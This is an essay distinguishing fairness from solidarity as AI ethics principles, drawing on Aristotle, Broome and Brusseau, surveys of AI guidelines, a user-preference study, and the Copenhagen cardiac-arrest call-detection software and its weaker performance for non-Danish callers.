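# Fairness and solidarity as principles in AI ethics, and how to tell them apart

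## What do fairness and solidarity mean as principles for AI?

Fairness and solidarity are principles for judging how benefits and burdens fall across a group. In its oldest philosophical version, fairness means that people who are alike in the relevant way get equal shares, and people who differ get correspondingly different shares. Solidarity commonly means either giving the most help to those who have least or making some sacrifice to support people with whom one shares a bond. Both words appear in the ethical guidelines that governments, companies and researchers have written for AI.

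Fairness and solidarity often lead to the same decision in AI work. Suppose a company learns that its speech recognition software has twice the error rate for speakers of one regional accent as for everyone else, and pays for more recordings of that accent to train the software on. One engineer may support the spending out of fairness, because those customers pay the same subscription as everyone else and should get the same service. Another may support it out of solidarity, because the product serves those customers worst. The two would disagree if those customers were on a cheaper plan, because the first engineer could then accept a gap in service and the second could not.

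### Fairness as proportion

Aristotle treated just distribution almost as a piece of arithmetic. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, a distribution has at least four terms, two persons and two shares, and it is just when the ratio between the shares equals the ratio between the persons:

person A : person B = A's share : B's share

Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, give a modern example that fits the formula. Anna has spent one day a week on a joint project and Beta three days a week, and when they split up the project is worth 20. The fair division is 5 for Anna and 15 for Beta. Equal shares of 10 would break the rule. Aristotle wrote that quarrels start when equals get unequal shares or when unequals get equal ones. Calling the rule "proportional fairness" distinguishes it from plain equality.

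The formula can be applied only after someone has decided which qualities of the persons count. Aristotle observed that everyone agrees shares should follow desert of some sort, but democrats measure it by free birth, oligarchs by wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats by virtue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about "treat like cases alike" as a rule for AI. It says the rule "commands assent and settles nothing", because people still have to decide which likenesses matter. In a hospital the relevant difference is usually how ill people are. For a hiring system it might be the ability to do the job, and for a lender the likelihood of repayment, though people argue about all of these.

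Anyone judging fairness also has to choose a comparison group, the people whose treatment is compared. A hospital can treat all its tumour patients alike while people in the next valley, whom no doctor ever referred, get no treatment. This is fair if the comparison group is the hospital's patients, but it may not be if the group includes all residents.

### Claims, and what fairness leaves out

John Broome, a British philosopher who trained as an economist, gave the old rule a more exact form in papers of 1984 and 1990. His central notion is the claim. Of the many reasons why a person should receive some good, only those that are duties owed to that person are claims. A sick patient has a claim to a doctor's attention. If the patient is also a gifted teacher whose pupils would benefit from a quick recovery, that is another reason to treat the patient, but not a duty owed to the patient. Claims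 can come from need, rights, a debt of gratitude or other sources, and Broome never offered a complete list. Need alone does not always create a claim, and Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* illustrates this with an onion. I may need one for dinner, but hardly anyone owes it to me, except perhaps a neighbour I have helped before.

On Broome's account, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. In Wintein and Heilmann's other example, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The two debts are equally binding, so each creditor should get the same fraction of what he is owed. Romeo can pay half of each debt, 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio, but paying a quarter of each, or nothing to either, would be just as fair. Fairness in this sense is purely comparative, meaning that it concerns how one person fares relative to another. It therefore permits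 levelling down, which is reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

Broome answers this apparent problem for his theory by saying that fairness is only part of morality. In his view, claims require people to satisfy them and, separately, to satisfy them proportionally. Only the second requirement belongs to fairness. If Romeo pays his two creditors 5 and 15 and keeps the remaining 20, he has done wrong, but he has not treated either creditor unfairly relative to the other.

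Several philosophers find that too narrow. Brad Hooker thinks fairness requires the greatest possible proportionate satisfaction of claims. Wintein and Heilmann build a theory in which fairness has both an absolute and a comparative side. Where the two conflict, their theory gives priority to satisfying claims as far as possible, and then to keeping satisfaction as proportionate as that allows.

The same disagreement arises in AI when a developer closes the gap between two groups of users by making the system worse for the group it serves well. On Broome's view this is not unfair, so any objection must rest on something other than fairness. On the rival view it can be unfair in itself, provided the users had a claim to a working system and not merely to the same system as everyone else. I suspect most people's reaction is closer to the rival view, but Broome's view has the advantage of separating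 two complaints that a team might otherwise confuse, that a system treats groups unfairly and that it serves people badly.

### Why a lottery can be fair

A kidney, unlike money, can't be divided, so when two people have equal claims to one, giving it to either treats them unequally. Tossing a coin reduces the unfairness by giving them equal chances, but only one gets the kidney. Broome therefore considers a lottery always second best. It is fairer than simply giving the kidney to one of them, but less fair than giving it to neither.

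Broome does not suggest throwing away a kidney to avoid unfairness, because the good that a transplant does outweighs the unfairness that remains after a draw for it. Sometimes the unfairness outweighs the good. Piller describes children who want different outings on a Sunday afternoon and would rather stay at home than watch a sibling win the draw. On Broome's theory, the children have some reason for this preference.

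For claims of unequal strength, Broome suggests a weighted lottery, which gives stronger claims a better chance. Hooker replied with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save a life and another needs it to save a little finger. A weighted lottery might give the second person one chance in a thousand, but Hooker saw nothing unfair in simply giving the medicine to the dying patient. Piller defends Broome by arguing that Broome's theory, properly read, supports this too, because a lottery between such unequal claims risks a worse unfairness than it cures. On this reading, weighted lotteries suit only claims of similar strength. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood raised a more practical objection in 2015, that the weights are almost impossible to work out. This objection is hard to answer, because a doctor can often say which of two patients is in greater need but would struggle to say by what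 factor.

### Solidarity as mutual support and as priority

The word "solidarity" comes from a Roman form of contract, the obligation *in solidum*, under which each signatory was liable for the debts of all the signatories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* (2023), the term passed from French legal usage into politics in the nineteenth century, when socialists and others were looking for something to replace the ties of church, family and guild.

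Solidarity as mutual support stays close to that origin. People who recognise a bond accept burdens for one another. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, in which residents rebuild their burned village together, each ready to help the others. The bond can be much weaker. In the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Solidarity* (2011), a report on medical ethics, people need only see themselves as similar in one respect that matters at the time, such as being about to miss the same connecting flight. But they must still be willing to accept a burden. Prainsack and Buyx (2017), in *What is Solidarity?*, speak of "enacted commitments", so warm feelings alone do not qualify. An AI example would be patients with a rare disease who share their scans to train a diagnostic system, giving up some privacy so that the next patient can be diagnosed sooner.

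Solidarity as priority means giving the most help to those who have least, with the aim of leaving nobody behind. For example, a health service with money for only one mobile screening unit would send it to the district with the fewest doctors. The staff don't need to feel any kinship with the people who live there. This idea reflects the influence of John Rawls, who defended a similar rule as a principle of justice, so "solidarity" may not be the right name for it.

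The two versions can call for helping different people. A wealthy passenger stranded by a delayed flight can hope for mutual support from the others in the queue, but has no claim under a rule that favours the worst off. A destitute stranger has a claim under that rule, but cannot hope for mutual support from a group they don't belong to. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics records the worry that whatever holds a group together also shuts others out. Still, the two versions overlap a good deal, because the members of a group who most need support are often its most vulnerable.

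Writers on AI do not always separate the different meanings of solidarity from each other or from fairness. In *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of Artificial Intelligence*, Luengo-Oroz (2019) asks that people share the prosperity and burdens that AI brings, which is mutual support or close to it, and that AI leave no human behind, which gives priority to those who otherwise would be. He also wants the sharing done "equally, and justly", which brings in fairness. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) puts more emphasis on the bond between people. It describes solidarity as a willingness to act with others who share an identity or a cause, and argues that developers can practise it only if they see themselves as part of the society they build for.

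### Brusseau's edge cases

The philosopher James Brusseau contrasted fairness with solidarity in a short paper, *Using Edge Cases to Disentangle Fairness and Solidarity in AI Ethics* (2021), which gave the problem its present form. He drew on practical work with a group of philosophers, computer scientists, doctors and lawyers organised out of the Frankfurt Big Data Lab in Germany. The group approaches companies that are developing AI, discusses the ethical, legal, medical and technical problems with them, and writes a report. One assessment, by Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, covered software in Copenhagen that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Another covered software that checks photographs of skin for cancer.

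Brusseau uses Aristotle's definition of fairness. The paper defines solidarity as inclusiveness, which in practice "distributes the maximum advantage to the most disadvantaged", so this is solidarity as priority. Solidarity as mutual support is not defined and appears only in an example from Simone de Beauvoir, in which a besieged town is running out of food. The citizens refuse to choose who will eat and instead attack the enemy together, in what amounts to collective suicide. Sharing a fate in this way is different from helping the hungriest.

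Brusseau argues that fairness and solidarity mostly recommend the same action, but for different reasons. A fair-minded engineer improves a system for a badly served group because its members are the equals of everyone else, while an engineer moved by solidarity does it because the group is being left out. Brusseau imagines the two working side by side without ever noticing that their ethics differ. The difference shows in edge cases, unusual situations in which principles that normally agree give different answers. The skin cancer software is one, because the people it serves less well are also less likely to get the disease. Brusseau also argues that no reasoning can rank one principle above the other. That is a much stronger claim, and it does not follow merely from the principles having different reasons.

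### Ten patients and four treatments

The paper's simplest case is a lottery for medical care. Brusseau calls it fair because every patient has an equal opportunity, but a failure of solidarity because some go untreated. A test of this could involve ten equally ill patients and four courses of treatment, where half a course does no good.

If a hospital can treat only four of ten patients, a lottery gives each a 40% chance. When the patients' claims are equal, the draw is fair in the sense that none of the six who go untreated can complain that the hospital favoured someone else. Broome would add that the result is still unequal. If one patient's claim were twice as strong as each of the others', a weighted draw would give that patient a chance of about 73% and the other nine about 36% each.

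To apply solidarity as priority, the hospital has to look at the rest of the patients' lives to identify the worst off, because all ten are equally ill. Suppose four have no savings and no other hospital within reach, while the other six could get treatment elsewhere at some expense. Priority then gives the four courses to those four, without a draw. One of the other six might object that equally ill patients should have an equal chance. Whether that objection succeeds depends on whether poor access to care strengthens a person's claim to treatment. If it does, fairness may also favour the same four.

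The lottery still leaves six patients with nothing, but so would any rule that gives out all four courses, so this is not much of an objection to the lottery in particular. A better objection is that a lottery ignores who the six are, and that a hospital may think its work is done once it has run an honest draw. Someone who wants to leave nobody behind would look for six more courses. With only four, the only way to give all ten patients the same outcome is to treat none of them. Solidarity and fairness, taken to extremes, can both support that outcome. Beauvoir's townspeople refuse to let some live at the expense of others, and Broome's strict fairness is perfectly satisfied when nobody gets anything.

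If solidarity means mutual support, the question becomes what the people involved will take on for each other. If the ten patients belong to the same association, they might hold the draw and have the four winners help pay for the others to travel to another hospital. A patient who can safely wait a month might give up a place. The healthy members of their insurance scheme might accept higher premiums to buy the missing courses. If the ten are strangers who recognise no bond, the hospital can't use this version of solidarity to decide what to do.

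### What an AI system hands out

AI systems usually give answers rather than courses of treatment, and some of those answers are wrong, so error rates take the place of shares in Aristotle's formula. Three of these rates matter here. An imaginary system that flags possible skin cancer in photographs of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, can illustrate them.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
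|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cancers that the system detects: 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people without cancer whom it wrongly flags, which is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have cancer. Here that is 80 out of 170, about 47%, so a person with a flag is slightly more likely than not to be healthy. (Medical papers also report specificity, the share of healthy people whom the system correctly leaves alone, 90% in this case. Brusseau describes it as the ratio of true alerts to false ones, which is closer to predictive value.)

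Suppose the same system, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, screens another 1,000 people, of whom only 20 have cancer. It finds 16 of the 20 cancers and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy people, so its predictive value drops to 16 out of 114, or about 14%. The system is equally good at detecting cancer in both groups and equally likely to flag a healthy person, but a flagged person in the second group is far less likely to have cancer, only because the disease is rarer there.

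Either group could be considered worse off. A flagged person in the second group is much more likely to be frightened by a false alarm, but the system misses 20 cancers in the first group and only 4 in the second. Raising the second group's predictive value to 47% would mean changing its sensitivity or its false positive rate, so these would no longer both match the first group's.

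## How do AI ethics guidelines treat the two principles?

A team that cannot agree which of those two groups is worse off might turn to the ethical guidelines that governments, companies and research bodies have written for AI. Most include fairness as a principle in some form. Few mention solidarity, and some of those that do group the two under one heading.

### A count from 2019

The usual evidence for this comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who examined whether the guidelines agreed with one another. They collected guidelines from four web pages that list such documents, six Google searches, and the references in the documents they found. By 23 April 2019 they had 84 guidelines, including 20 from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom. No African or South American country had issued its own. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and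 two then sorted the tags that concerned ethics into eleven principles.

Justice and fairness appeared in 68 of the 84 documents (81%), second only to transparency, which appeared in 73. Solidarity came last, appearing in 6 (7%). In the same year, Luengo-Oroz called for solidarity to be a core principle.

The gap is partly due to how Jobin and colleagues sorted terms. They put a long list under justice and fairness, including equality, diversity, redress, access and inclusion, but only three under solidarity: the word itself, "social security" and "cohesion". Brusseau defines solidarity as inclusiveness, so a guideline asking developers to leave nobody out could meet his definition and still count only as a fairness document in the review. The review therefore probably undercounts solidarity as priority, but finding out by how much would require rereading the 84 texts.

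The six documents also differ in what they call for. A global federation of trade unions and the South Korean government call for a strong social safety net. Finland's economics ministry wants the benefits of AI redistributed so that society holds together, and the campaign group Women Leading in AI is concerned with jobs. The other two documents come from European advisory groups, one asking for respect for vulnerable people and the other warning about data collection.

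The safety net goes furthest beyond what fairness requires. An employer that replaces all its clerks with software treats them alike, and may have broken no promise to any of them. A safety net is a form of mutual support because it makes people who still have jobs help support those who have lost theirs. Respect for vulnerable people adds less, because fairness already requires it wherever greater need gives someone a stronger claim.

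### Solidarity under the heading of justice

The warning about data came from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018), which advises the European Commission. The fourth of the nine principles in its statement on AI is "Justice, equity, and solidarity", and most of the text under that heading concerns fairness. The group wants equal access to the benefits of AI, fair distribution of those benefits within and between societies, and early action against discriminatory bias in training data. It also wants training in science and technology to reach disadvantaged regions in particular, which is a small step towards giving priority to those who have least.

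The group discusses solidarity on its own only near the end, where it warns that detailed data on individuals "will put pressure on the idea of solidarity". It gives social insurance and healthcare as examples of the mutual assistance it has in mind. An insurer that can't tell its members apart has to charge them much the same, so the healthy help to pay for the sick. With enough data, it can estimate what each member will cost and set premiums to match, which insurers call actuarial fairness. The heading therefore pairs solidarity with a word that an insurer could use to justify undermining it, and the group gives no sign of having noticed this problem.

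A few months later, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, condensed 47 AI principles from six sets into five. Four came from medical ethics, and the fifth, "explicability", covers both understanding how a system works and knowing who is accountable for it. Solidarity is part of the justice principle, which is headed "Justice: Promoting Prosperity and Preserving Solidarity". The word "preserving" implies that solidarity already exists and that AI might damage it. They found that only one of the six bodies, the European Group on Ethics, had defended solidarity, and suggested that this might be because the group is European.

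Elsewhere, the same article gives solidarity a larger role. Floridi and colleagues want solidarity between people who lose out from AI today and people who will gain from it tomorrow, so that the transition is "as fair as possible". Here solidarity is a means to fairness. They also recommend a "solidarity mechanism", perhaps set up with insurers, for severe risks in industries that rely heavily on AI. If this means a common fund, companies that had done nothing wrong would help pay for another company's disaster, which fairness does not obviously require. However, the article does not say who would pay in.

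### Two separate principles in Montréal

The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has separate principles for solidarity and equity. According to the news agency Pressenza, the draft for public consultation had seven values, including justice but not solidarity, and the final version had ten principles. Both Jobin and colleagues and Floridi and colleagues date the text they used to 2017, which may be why neither credits the Declaration with solidarity. When Marc-Antoine Dilhac presented the finished text to a Canadian parliamentary committee, he said that solidarity "is not found in other documents", according to openparliament.ca. The European Group on Ethics had already used the word, but a principle devoted to it was unusual.

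The Declaration treats solidarity mostly as a matter of human relationships. It says AI must be compatible with "the bonds of solidarity among people and generations". Developers should aim to reduce isolation, hospitals should consider a patient's ties to family and staff, and nobody should use AI to replace people in work that depends on good human relationships. The Declaration also opposes encouraging cruelty to robots that look like people or animals. Catharina Rudschies has since raised a similar worry, that AI may disrupt the relations between people on which solidarity depends.

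The solidarity principle covers something that fairness does not. Suppose a care home replaces its night staff with robots on every floor, and the robots work equally well for all residents. No resident is treated worse than another, so the change is not unfair on a comparative view of fairness such as Broome's. The solidarity principle would still be a reason against the change, because residents who wake at night would no longer have a person to talk to.

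Help for the worst off comes under the equity principle instead. This principle rules out discrimination, but it also requires AI to benefit everyone "by reducing social inequalities and vulnerabilities", and it guarantees access to basic digital tools. Brusseau would call much of this solidarity. The clause that allows people to donate their data to research, like the patients with a rare disease who share their scans, comes under privacy. The European Group on Ethics also raised a possible right to "meaningful human contact" under its privacy principle, whereas in the Montréal Declaration it would belong under solidarity.

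The solidarity principle in the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* does include a clause on distribution, under which AI should help to bring about a "more equitable and mutual distribution of individual and collective risks". "Equitable" suggests that each person bears a proper share, while "mutual" suggests that people carry some of one another's. In an insurance scheme these can require different premiums. The Declaration does not rank its ten principles. Readers are to interpret them consistently so that they don't conflict, and may give one more weight than another if circumstances call for it. An insurer and a patients' association could both accept that instruction and still disagree about the premiums.

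### The EU expert group and UNESCO

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. *Towards a responsible innovation* lists the guidelines' four principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which leaves out solidarity. Jobin and colleagues nevertheless included the guidelines among the six documents they counted under solidarity, because of the request to respect potentially vulnerable persons and groups. A developer could respect these people and groups for reasons of fairness alone.

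UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* sets out four values and a longer list of principles, the third of which is "fairness and non-discrimination". The value closest to solidarity is "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". "Interconnected" suggests a bond between people, which fairness does not require, since two strangers who will never meet can still be treated fairly relative to each other. The heading does not specify what anyone would have to give up for the sake of that bond.

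### Official texts of 2026

In November 2026 the European Group on Ethics returned to the subject in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement with the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. Its abstract mentions neither solidarity nor fairness. In it, the two groups argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice, and they recommend stronger testing and human oversight for AI that is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They include fundamental rights and democratic accountability among the things to safeguard. The abstract can't show that the European Group on Ethics has given up its concern for social insurance, but the group no longer presents that concern as a main point.

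A month earlier, on 6 October, the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. The law professor Yuval Shany summarises it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. His account of the preamble uses neither "fairness" nor "solidarity". The closest term to fairness is non-discrimination, which he lists with privacy and decent labour standards among the rights that AI puts at risk.

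Parts of the preamble could still rest on solidarity. It mentions harm to people in vulnerable situations and the digital divide between countries. It also calls for sharing knowledge and transferring technology so that developing countries can take a full and equal part in discussions about AI. A rich country might share these things because it recognises a bond with poorer countries, or because those countries have the least. It might also think that every country has an equal claim to be heard, which is a reason of fairness. Shany's summary does not show which reason the Council had in mind.

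The UN still uses the word "solidarity". Its Independent Expert on human rights and international solidarity discussed artificial intelligence in a July 2024 report to the General Assembly, *Human rights and international solidarity* (Bailliet, 2024).

### What users choose

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* measured how much AI users care about the eleven principles from the 2019 review. The 829 participants were recruited online, with 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. Each participant imagined being a patient, a loan applicant or a student, then made eleven choices, each between two AI systems. Each system had four of the principles, picked at random and briefly explained. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each principle added to a system's appeal.

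Privacy came first, with a score of 0.226, and justice and fairness second, with 0.176. Solidarity and sustainability came last, with no statistically significant difference between them. Solidarity's score is zero because the researchers used it as the baseline for the other ten principles, so the zero does not mean that people gave it no value.

The gaps are also smaller than a ranking suggests. In the model the researchers used, if two systems are identical except that one has fairness where the other has solidarity, the chance of choosing the fair one is

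1 / (1 + e^(−0.1755)) ≈ 0.54

so about 54 people in 100 would pick fairness and 46 solidarity.

Participants varied widely around that average. The researchers sorted them into four types. The largest, 47% of the sample, slightly favored responsibility and had almost no preference among the other principles. Fairness was the most popular principle among another 32%, who by the same formula would choose it over solidarity about 64 times in 100. Fairness also came first among people imagining a loan application, but it mattered less than average to those imagining a course of study.

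The participants' idea of solidarity came from three short phrases: "designed to support social cohesion", "rights of workers are respected" and "social safety net a core principle". None of these mentions helping the worst off first. The safety net comes close to mutual support, but it is hard to see what it would mean for diagnostic software. The Chinese version is even less clear, because its phrase for "social safety" could easily suggest public order. For fairness, participants read that the system was designed to be fair, that it prevented bias and that they could appeal against its decisions.

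A loan applicant has an obvious personal interest in being able to appeal, and much less in the rights of the workers who built the system. The result may therefore show that people prefer protections for themselves to protections for others. It does not show that participants understood the difference between the two principles, because the researchers did not test for that. They also acknowledge that they did not measure whether participants saw connections between principles. But they conclude that developers of health systems can appropriately give solidarity a lower priority. This has some support as advice on attracting customers, but the experiment asked participants only to imagine being users, and the people a system leaves out are not its customers.

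## When do fairness and solidarity recommend the same action?

Fairness and solidarity recommend the same action when the people a system serves worst need it as much as everyone else does. Brusseau illustrates this with software that monitors emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. The software misses more cases when the caller does not speak Danish, and both principles support fixing that.

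### How the Copenhagen system works

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with each minute without resuscitation. The patient is unconscious, so someone else has to ring 112, the emergency number. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, used to miss about a quarter of arrests. Only about 1% of calls involve a cardiac arrest, so each dispatcher handles 10 to 20 a year.

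Stig Nikolaj Blomberg of Copenhagen's emergency medical service worked with a Danish company, Corti, on software to help dispatchers recognize cardiac arrests. Corti trained it on recordings of calls from 2014. A speech recognition model turns the conversation into text, and a second model uses the text so far to estimate, every second, how likely a cardiac arrest is. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a caller who says that the patient is unconscious, which raises the estimate, and then mentions blue lips, which raises it again. Once the estimate passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen, which the dispatcher can act on or ignore.

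An earlier version also used background sounds, because a patient in cardiac arrest often gasps in a distinctive way. But it misclassified passing buses and scraping chairs as gasps. The final version uses only words, so it has no other signal to use when it can't make out the caller's language.

### What the trial found

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the software, run between September 2018 and December 2019. Each time the software flagged a possible arrest, chance determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers removed the false alarms and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation. This left 654 confirmed arrests.

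| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

Neither difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Dispatchers also took the same time to recognise an arrest, about 1.7 minutes on average, whether or not they saw an alert.

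The software itself processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests. It identified 85.0% of the arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But it also raised far more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% for the dispatchers. If dispatchers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have caught the 54 arrests they missed, but would also have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, a rise of 2.7%. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the dispatchers had not acted on the alerts, and that the researchers should have given them more training. Zicari and colleagues suggest that so many false alarms may have led dispatchers to ignore the true ones.

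The comparison between the two groups included only calls for which the software had raised an alert, so it can't show how well the system served callers who spoke other languages. If the software turned a call in Polish into gibberish and raised no alert, the comparison left that call out. The call would count as a miss in the overall sensitivity of 85.0%, but the trial report does not break that figure down by language.

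### Callers who do not speak Danish

Zicari and colleagues looked at the language problem more directly. Their assessment was not fully independent, because Blomberg took part and co-wrote the article, though they excluded Corti to avoid a conflict of interest. In one workshop, they heard that the software missed more cardiac arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect, but they give no figures.

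The cause seems to be that the speech recognition model was built for Danish, so it matched the sounds of English calls to Danish words. It often worked anyway, and nobody could explain why it failed on some calls and not others. Some of the dispatchers speak English or German, so the software may have done worse than they did for these callers, even though it did better on average.

Zicari and colleagues write that the system was trained only on Danish data, but also that Swedish and English speakers were well represented. Both would be true if "Danish data" means calls made in Denmark, some of them by Swedish and English speakers.

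Both principles recommend either training the software on calls that better represent the whole population or warning dispatchers when a call is unlike those it was trained on. A warning would be much cheaper. It would not help the software detect more cardiac arrests, but it might stop a dispatcher from being reassured by the absence of an alert.

In *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) later asked trained auditors to review the mistakes the software made during the trial period. In 31% of the cardiac arrests the software missed, callers described a completely different condition, and in 28% they reported that the patient was breathing normally. The auditors found language barriers in 23%.

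Calculating the size of the gap from that last figure also requires knowing what share of all arrest calls involved a language barrier. In this analysis the software missed 15.5% of arrests. If 23% of all arrest calls involved a language barrier, there would be no gap. If only 10% did (an invented figure), the software would have detected about 64% of arrests reported across a language barrier and 87% of the rest. A gap is likely, given what the workshop heard, but nobody has published its size.

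### What has happened to the system since

Copenhagen put the software into regular use in autumn 2020, a few months before Blomberg and colleagues published the trial. Region Hovedstaden's *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), a catalogue of the region's AI projects, describes the software as a permanent aid for dispatchers, under a Danish heading that translates as "Artificial intelligence saves more lives". The trial does not support that heading, since it did not measure survival and found no significant improvement in recognition.

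Gregers, Kjølbye and colleagues (2022) wrote more candidly in *Forbedring af overlevelsen efter hjertestop uden for hospital* that the region had made the software standard despite the trial result, while paying more attention to how dispatchers used it. They added that North Denmark was working on a similar system. In December 2023, *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* still described the software as part of daily practice in Copenhagen.

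This makes Copenhagen unusual. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published since 2021 and concluded that AI is still far from routine use in emergency services. Only two of the studies were randomised trials, one of them Copenhagen's. The studies often did not fully report which languages their data covered, so Copenhagen's language problem may well exist elsewhere, unmeasured.

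### Two arguments for adding languages

The fairness argument is that patients in equal danger have equal claims to detection. Two patients whose hearts have stopped are in equal danger whatever language the people around them speak, so language is not a relevant difference. If the software detects 90% of cardiac arrests reported in Danish and 70% of those reported in Polish, it treats patients with equal claims unequally.

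This argument is even stronger because the caller and the patient are different people. A Danish man gets worse service if his Polish wife rings 112 than if a Danish neighbour does. His chances depend on who happened to find him, which could hardly strengthen or weaken his claim to help.

The argument from solidarity as priority starts with the people who get least from the system. Here, they are the people whose callers speak a language the software handles badly, so improving detection for them should come first. The argument does not depend on comparing their danger with anyone else's. Brusseau adds that the rarer and more remote a language is, the higher its priority. An engineer trying to help as many callers as possible would usually start instead with the most widely spoken of the missing languages.

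Brusseau supports each argument with a passage from Zicari and colleagues. For fairness, he quotes their concern that the training data may not be diverse enough for non-native speakers to get the same outcome. For solidarity, he quotes their statement that the software works best for Danish speakers and that ethnic minorities would suffer discrimination. He notes that swapping the two passages would make no practical difference. That seems right, and the passage about discrimination may suit fairness better, because complaints of discrimination are normally about unequal treatment.

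The assessment could hardly have recorded which principle its members had in mind. They sorted each issue under one of the EU expert group's four principles, which include fairness but not solidarity, so they put the language gap under fairness. A member who objected to the gap because it left minorities behind would have had to file that objection under fairness too. The members also worked from a list of common ethical tensions that included "personalization vs. solidarity", but none of the nine tensions they recorded mentions solidarity.

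### Why the two arguments agree

The two principles pick the same group when all groups have equal need. Let *n* be a group's need and *s* the level of service it gets. Under Aristotle's formula, service is fair when *s/n* is the same for every group, so the next unit of effort should go to the group with the lowest *s/n*. Under solidarity as priority, it should go to the group with the lowest *s*. The table applies both rules to invented detection rates for two groups, with *n* set at 1 for each because a cardiac arrest is equally dangerous in both.

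| Caller's language | Need (*n*) | Detection rate (*s*) | *s/n* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Danish | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Polish | 1 | 70% | 0.7 |

Both rules select Polish. They would select the same language whatever the detection rates, because dividing every *s* by the same number does not change which is lowest. If new training data raises detection in Polish to 80%, both rules still select Polish, and continue to until the rates are equal. With more languages, both rules would rank them in the same order. The rules can differ only when needs are unequal, as in the skin cancer case.

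Fairness and solidarity recommend the same action here only on the question of where to add effort. Fairness in Broome's sense would also permit levelling down, by switching the software off for everyone. Solidarity as priority would not recommend this, because Polish speakers would lose whatever help they had been getting.

Even when fairness and solidarity agree, both can conflict with the aim of saving as many lives as possible, so their agreement does not settle what to do. Suppose that callers report 900 cardiac arrests a year in Danish and 100 in Polish. With the same budget, a team could raise the detection rate by 2 percentage points for Danish or by 10 points for Polish. Improving Danish would find 18 more arrests a year, and improving Polish would find 10. Fairness and solidarity both favour improving Polish, but a team that wanted to detect as many arrests as possible would improve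 Danish.

Something like this seems to have happened in Copenhagen. Brusseau reports that the software was optimised for the languages commonly heard in the city, to give "maximum help with limited resources". If so, the conflict that mattered in practice was between helping the most people and following either fairness or solidarity.

Rare languages are also hard to add, because the software needs recordings of real emergencies. Copenhagen has about 1,000 cardiac arrests a year, so a language spoken by 1% of callers would supply about ten examples a year. Corti had similar trouble when it tested its technology in France and Italy with the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). EENA's *Detecting out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using artificial intelligence* mentions problems with data privacy and with obtaining the necessary data.

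More training data may not be the best way to help these callers. In the trial, alerts did not lead dispatchers to recognise significantly more arrests, so better alerts for Polish speakers might not do so either. The software also depends on the dispatcher asking useful questions and the caller understanding them. If the two share no language, an interpreter who joins the call within seconds could do more good than a better model. In the rule above, *s* should therefore measure how often the whole service recognises an arrest, not just how often the software does.

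### A wealthy visitor

The argument from solidarity is less clear when the person the system serves worst is otherwise well off. Suppose a wealthy businessman and his wife, who speak only Georgian, are visiting Copenhagen. His heart stops and she calls 112. If the software detects only 50% of cardiac arrests reported in Georgian, both rules put Georgian ahead of Polish.

His wealth doesn't affect the fairness argument. He is in as much danger as any other patient, so his claim to detection is equally strong. Someone could exclude him only by narrowing the comparison group, for example to residents whose taxes fund the service, and that would be hard to defend for an emergency line that answers anyone who rings.

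Under solidarity as priority, the result depends on what counts as having least. The Georgian-speaking businessman is badly served by the software but not badly off. Brusseau would give the most to "those who have least", and he uses the phrase in both senses. In the Copenhagen case, he means the people who get least from the software, which puts Georgian speakers first. When he introduces the principle, however, his example is cancer screening, which he would tilt towards people who normally have the least access to medical care. By that standard, a low-paid Polish-speaking cleaner who rarely sees a doctor comes before the businessman, even though the software detects 70% of cardiac arrests reported in Polish and only 50% of those reported in Georgian. Fairness and solidarity then recommend different actions, although the medical need is the same.

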